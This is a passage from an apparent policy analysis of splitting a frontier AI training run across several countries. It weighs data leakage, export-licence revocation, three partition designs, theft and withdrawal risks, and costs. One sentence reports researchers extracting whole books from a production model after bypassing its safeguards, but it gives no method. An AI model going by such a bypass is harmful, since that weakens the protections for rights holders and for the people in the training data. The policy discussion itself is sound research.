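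The attack fails when the number of tokens in a batch is much larger than the layer's width, because every word then passes the test. In the example, the width d is 25,600, and D's share of each batch is 6 million tokens, or 234 times the width. A fragment sent every 24 steps combines gradients from 144 million tokens. Adam has also rescaled those gradients, and the site has rounded the result to 4 bits. D's records therefore probably can't be read directly from such an update.

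A more realistic attack compares versions of the model. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2020) shows that someone with access to a model before and after an update can learn details of the new training data by looking for phrases that have become much more probable. In a full-copy split, every partner always has such versions. If the partners can see D's update separately, they can apply it to their own copy and query the result.

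Every site has the finished model, which can also leak training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. For the example model that is 450 gigabytes, or about half a percent of its 80 terabytes of training text. Most records would leave no readable trace, but repeated or unusual passages could be stored whole. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang (2026) got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce entire books almost word for word after bypassing its safeguards.

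In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. If the example model fails this test, its weights are personal data, and every update that leaves the EU may be a restricted transfer. China's draft is similar but blunter, since it controls a model according to the data used to train it.

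The sites can use secure aggregation to hide their individual updates from each other. Before sending its update, D adds a random number to each value, and A subtracts the same number from the matching value in its own update. The total is still correct, but neither update is readable alone. This protects D from the synchronizer, though A, B and C could still find D's update by pooling what they know. The masking also prevents the synchronizer from checking any one site's update for sabotage.

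Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee. Each site limits how much any one piece of text can change the update and then adds noise, so the result would be nearly the same without that text. This still weakens the model considerably. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with a billion weights trained this way, showed no detectable memorization but performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. For a frontier run, the parties would do better to train normally on most of the data and leave out records that must never leak. Removing duplicates and names from the rest would reduce the risk of leaks, but not enough to satisfy a law that forbids any transfer.

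### A licence revoked on day 60

Suppose site A is in the United States, and BIS has licensed it to exchange updates with B, C and D. American regulations let BIS suspend or revoke such a licence without notice, and suppose it does so on day 60.

If each country holds a full copy of the model, A has to stop sending updates. It could still receive them, but they would soon be of little use because B, C and D would be correcting a version of the model that no longer matched A's. Each side therefore trains separately with half the computing power and finishes on day 140, 40 days late, as it would after a physical withdrawal.

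American export controls could do more damage to the run than A's withdrawal. They apply to American technology even when it is abroad, so B might need Washington's permission to send C any weights that include A's work. If Washington refused and the three remaining governments complied, they could no longer train together. B and C would each need 200 days to finish alone, and D would need 400. If they ignored the refusal, they would still finish on day 140 but could face penalties, such as losing access to American chips.

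In a layer split, training stops within one step if the licence covered activations, because A may no longer send them to B. The other participants would be physically able to unlock their backups of A's layers, but they would risk breaking American law.

A temporary suspension delays the run less if each site has a full copy of the model. If the suspension lasted 19 days, as Anthropic's did, B, C and D would do 9.5 days' worth of training during it. The four sites would then need another 30.5 days together and finish on about day 110. This assumes A's separate work is discarded, because the two versions would probably not merge well after about 63,000 steps apart. If the model's layers were split across the sites, the run would lose all 19 days.

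Notice would help more than any technical measure. If a host with share s of the computing power must give n days' notice, and R days of work remain, the delay is

(R − n) × s / (1 − s)

For A on day 60, a notice period of 30 days reduces the delay from 40 days to 10, and a period of 40 days eliminates it. A rule requiring at least 100 days' notice would protect the whole run if the government followed it.

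### What to settle before the first step

The parties would need a treaty or a general licence, meaning a standing permission for everything within its terms. It should settle at least the following:

- **Scope.** One permission covers checkpoints, updates, fragments, activations, code and logs for the whole run, including the period after it passes 10²⁶ operations.
- **People.** Engineers get access because of their role, whatever their nationality. Otherwise each new employee from a fifth country could need a separate licence.
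- **Onward transfers.** The partners may send weights and backup keys to one another without returning to the original exporter. The agreement should also say which country's technology the joint model is, since American rules can cover a foreign product if enough of its value comes from controlled American content.
- **Chips.** The licence includes spare parts, repairs and software updates as well as the first delivery.
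- **Data.** The parties decide whether updates and weights count as personal data, which records stay out of training, and who responds if someone has a legal right to deletion.
- **Revocation.** Each government accepts a list of permitted grounds and a notice period, and may not order its site's operator to hide an order from the partners.
- **After the run.** The agreement says who may keep, use, modify and pass on the finished model, and what happens to copies if the partnership ends.

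Each government must also make these promises binding on its own agencies. An American president could sign an agreement while BIS kept its power to revoke licences without notice, so the notice period would have to be written into the regulations or, better, a statute. A licence under ordinary Chinese procedures would have a similar weakness while the catalogue was still changing.

The closest precedent is AUKUS, which Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021 as a defence partnership for sharing submarine and other military technology. On 1 September 2024, after Congress changed the law, an American exemption began letting approved companies in the three countries trade most defence items without individual licences. It still excludes a list of sensitive technologies. Three of the closest allies therefore took three years to obtain part of the permission that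 a split run would need before training could start.

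## Comparing three designs for the same run

Suppose four governments have agreed to share the example run and are choosing between three designs.

- Design 1 gives every site a full copy of the model. The sites have 50, 20, 20 and 10 percent of the computing power and combine their results with Decoupled DiLoCo.
- Design 2 divides the layers among the same four sites by share, so A holds 64 layers, B 26, C 25 and D 13. No layer exists in two countries, even as an encrypted backup.
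- Design 3 has four equal sites. A and B both hold layers 1 to 64, and C and D both hold layers 65 to 128. A and C process half of each batch together, and B and D process the other half.

The table compares the three designs using the same tests. The last two rows count from day 60, when 40 days of work remain, and assume that no government has other chips.

| Test | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 |
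|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (gigabits per second) | 6.4 per site | 950 each way at three borders | 475 each way between the halves, 3.2 between sites with the same half |
| Hosts that must combine to hold the whole model | 1 | 4 | 2 (four of the six pairs) |
| Hosts that must withdraw to halt the run | 4 | 1 | 2 (the other two pairs) |
| Days for a host that seizes its site to finish alone | A 80, B or C 200, D 400 | A 80–200, D 400–1,000 | 160–400 |
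| Days for the others to finish after one withdrawal | 80 without A, 50 without B or C, 44 without D | 80–200 without A, 44–111 without D | 80 |

The low end of each range assumes that an incomplete set of layers is as useful as a full checkpoint, and the high end assumes that it is useless. For D's host, which has 13 layers, the true figure is probably close to 1,000 days.

In design 3, losing one site halves the training speed. If A withdraws, B and D continue processing their half of each batch, but C stops work because it no longer receives activations. The remaining 40 days of work then take 80. The parties could cut this to 53 days by moving 21 of the first 64 layers to C and D, but each of those sites would then hold 85 of the 128 layers.

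If D withdrew as well, the run would not slow any further, because C could take D's place. This works only if B and C are already connected, which they don't need to be in normal operation. The parties should therefore connect each site to both sites in the other half.

The governments also have to decide which of them will hold the same half of the model. The two most likely to act together against the others should probably share a half, so that they cannot assemble the whole model. This arrangement makes sense only if the others can accept that those two could stop the run.

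We can extend the earlier theft example, with its 5 percent chance of success at each site, to all three designs. Suppose each host also has a 5 percent chance of withdrawing during the run, and that all thefts and withdrawals are independent.

| Design | Chance that the thief gets the whole model | Chance that withdrawals halt the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | under 0.001% | 18.5% |
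| 3 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The real risks of theft in designs 2 and 3 are higher, because all four sites run the same software and one flaw could expose them all. Even so, design 3 avoids the worst result of either design 1 or design 2. The main alternative to it is a layer split with encrypted backups, which requires three governments to assemble the model instead of two. But with design 3, the run continues after a withdrawal without anyone having to agree to unlock a backup.

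### How far the network evidence supports each design

Design 3 puts half as much traffic on its busiest links as design 2. Every token crosses all three borders in design 2 but only one in design 3, where two pairs of sites share the load.

Both designs need reserved capacity. *PowerScale* (2026), a paper on training across distant data centres, calls pipeline parallelism "highly inefficient and brittle" over a standard wide-area network. *GeoPipe* (2025) connected data centres across 120 kilometres at a total of 3.2 terabits per second, using optical equipment that prevents data loss. That would be enough to carry traffic in both directions across one of design 2's borders. But losses become more common with distance, and an ocean crossing is about fifty times longer.

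Design 1 is much less demanding with Decoupled DiLoCo, but may not be with ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI calculates that fibre delays hardly matter across 4,800 kilometres, whereas *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) warns that they can significantly reduce chip utilisation at only tens to hundreds of kilometres. The effect depends largely on how often the software has to wait for a reply within each step, which the parties can find out only by testing their own program.

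Design 1 also makes it easier for countries to contribute the chips they already have. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google combined two generations of its chips in one run. A layer split can also use mixed chips, but the designer has to give each site a share of the layers that matches its actual speed, or the slowest site will slow down the rest.

### Choosing the shares

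In a full-copy split with no outside chips, equal shares are the best protection against the strongest host. With four sites of 25 percent each, a host that seized its site on day 60 would need another 160 days to finish the run alone, twice as long as A's host would need with the original shares. The other three sites together would need 53 days.

Design 3 depends even more on equal shares, because the sites that hold the same layers have to be able to replace each other. Suppose these sites hold a fraction f of the model's layers, and those that remain after a withdrawal have a fraction r of the original computing power. If they are the slowest part of the run, then

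days to finish = R × f / r

where R is the days of work remaining. With four equal sites, this gives 40 × 0.5 / 0.25, or 80 days.

This design doesn't work when one host has 50 percent of the computing power. The most even way to pair the original sites is A with D and B with C, which gives the pairs 60 and 40 percent of the computing power. If the designer divides the layers in the same proportion, the run still takes 100 days. But if A withdraws with 40 days left, D has to do 60 percent of the work with 10 percent of the chips, and those 40 days become 240. Pairing A with B instead reduces this to 140 days, but A and B then each hold 70 percent of the layers.

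A could also hold one half alone while B, C and D shared the other. The run would go at full speed, but A's host could halt it alone and would need only one partner to assemble the model. Forethought's proposal puts half the computing power in the United States, so it would fit design 3 only if the United States contributed less. Dividing the American half between two sites in the country wouldn't help, since one government could seize both.

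The completion formula adds a host's chips elsewhere to those at its site, so both count equally. The parties can therefore choose the shortest time in which they would accept a host finishing the run alone, and calculate how many chips that allows. If they want a host to need at least 200 days to finish after a seizure on day 60, the chips at its site and elsewhere must total no more than 20 percent of the run's computing power, or about 7,000 Nvidia H100 chips. B would meet this limit only if its country had no other AI chips, while D's country could have up to 3,500 others.

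Few countries with an AI industry would pass such a test. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100s, so 7,000 H100s would be 0.035 percent of the total. The next table assumes that a host with site D's share and a full copy can requisition a tenth of the other AI chips in its country. The American and Chinese shares are Epoch AI's estimates for computing power added since 2022.

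| Country's share of the world's AI computing power | Days to finish from day 60 |
|---|---|
| 72% (United States) | 1 |
| 10% (China) | 7 |
| 1% | 60 |
| 0.1% | 255 |

The first figure is theoretical because that many chips could not work efficiently on batches this size. But no choice of shares would make the United States or China a weak host for a run this small.

The parties should measure national capacity in operations per second rather than electricity use. Europe 2031 estimates that China has about 11 percent of the world's AI computing power when measured by electricity use, but only about 5 percent when measured in H100s, because Chinese chips are less efficient.

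Inspectors should also look beyond the largest sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that three of the 60 largest are in China, and that the largest sites together account for roughly 27 percent of deployed AI computing power. An inspector who counted only those would miss nearly three quarters of the total. Location matters more than ownership here, because any government can requisition the chips on its territory, even though five American companies own 71 percent of the total, according to Epoch AI.

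Based on present capacity, the most suitable hosts are countries such as Australia, Italy and South Korea, where Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known AI clusters in operation. This may change, because South Korea plans several large sites, and Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, with 37 percent of that in France.

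The parties would therefore have to repeat the calculation just before training. If a host's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate You finds for worldwide sales, it would be about 25 times as large after the three and a half years it can take to build a site. A host whose chips equaled 10 percent of the run's capacity at signing would have 2.5 times that capacity when training began. A larger run would offset this growth.

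### What splitting costs

At Epoch AI's prices, a single campus for the example run would cost about $590 million. Construction would cost $216 million (24 megawatts at $9 million each), and the racks would cost $375 million (125 racks of 72 chips at $3 million per rack).

Laying new fibre would be far too expensive at this scale. The trenches in Epoch AI's design would cost about $250 million regardless of traffic, which is over 40 percent of the price of the campus. *GeoPipe* calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks between data centres impractical because of their cost and poor use of capacity. That seems right for a run this small but wrong for Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run.

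The parties to the example run should lease cable capacity instead. Suppose a transatlantic cable that carries 200 terabits per second costs $300 million. Each border in design 2 would use about 1 percent of that capacity, worth $3 million, so three borders would use $9 million worth. Design 1 would use almost no capacity.

Lost efficiency costs more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with chips of this generation earns nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, the example run uses capacity worth about $1.6 million a day. Design 1 would take six days to a month longer than training on a single campus, depending on which estimate of DiLoCo's penalty is right. The delay would cost $10 million to $47 million.

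In designs 2 and 3, the delay between sites adds only about a day to the run, or $2 million. If the sites did no better than Pluralis's volunteer network, the run would take 60 more days and cost $95 million more. Good data centres should come much closer to the lower figure. Design 3 also has only two replicas, so any penalty from DiLoCo should be negligible.

Building in several countries adds fairly little to the cost of a run, because computing equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost and has similar prices everywhere. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank paper, finds that the cost of producing computing power differs by only 12 to 20 percent across 85 countries. If the half of the run outside A's country cost 20 percent more, it would add 10 percent, or about $16 million, to the cost of the whole run. Lokshin adds that modest problems with regulation,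 financing and trust can outweigh a country's advantage in cheap power, and a split run would face those problems in each host country.

The engineering cost is the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI says that splitting a run complicates checkpoints, scheduling and synchronization, adds points of failure and requires several sets of permits, but it gives no figure. A rough guess is $50 million, which would pay for 50 engineers for two years at $500,000 a year each.

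| Extra cost | Design 1 | Designs 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leased fibre | under $1 million | under $10 million |
| Lost efficiency | $10–47 million | $2–95 million |
| Dearer locations | up to $16 million | up to $16 million |
| Engineering (a guess) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Total | $60–114 million | $52–171 million |

Splitting would therefore add roughly 10 to 30 percent to the price of the campus. The parties would also lose some flexibility. Epoch AI points out that distant sites can't adopt a new training method that needs heavy communication, while a single campus could still use any method designed for distant sites.

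Waiting for the slowest site could cost more than all of this. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that getting from approval to first operation takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. If A is in the United States, B in Britain, C in South Korea and D in Germany, Design 2 can't start until D is ready, 18 months after A. In their model, an 18-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $877 million over its life. Scaled to the example run's capacity, the loss would be about $210 million if all of that capacity stood idle for 18 months.

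Design 1 could start at site A and add the other sites later, but this would defeat the purpose of the split. Site A could finish the whole run alone in 200 days, about three months before the British site opened. The parties would do better to rent space in existing data centres, since even site A needs only 12 megawatts.

Splitting much larger runs might save time. According to Epoch AI, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the American grid take over 55 months, and utilities may prefer several smaller customers in different regions.

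### Checks for judging a proposal

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| List every place that will hold complete weights, including checkpoint storage, the synchronizer and the machines used for testing and reinforcement learning. | The layers are in four countries, but one engineering team keeps all the checkpoints. |
| For each host, add its share of the run to the other chips it could requisition when training starts. | The proposal gives only shares of the run, or measures national capacity in gigawatts. |
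| For every pair of hosts, write down whether they could assemble the model or halt the run. | Two close allies hold complementary halves, or two sites that count as separate have the same host. |
| Run the planned software over the actual routes for several weeks. | The figures come from a supplier, or from a much smaller model on a network within one country. |
| Disconnect each site in turn during a trial run. | The others need a file, a password or an engineer from the missing site. |
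| Ask what the others would physically lack if one government ordered a stop. | They could restart by changing a setting. |
| Compare the notice period in every licence with the length of the run. | A government can revoke permission without notice. |
| Decide where the finished model will run. | Every party receives a complete copy on day 100, though the purpose was to keep any one government from having it. |
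| Base the schedule on the slowest site. | One host's site will be ready so early that it could finish the run before the others join. |
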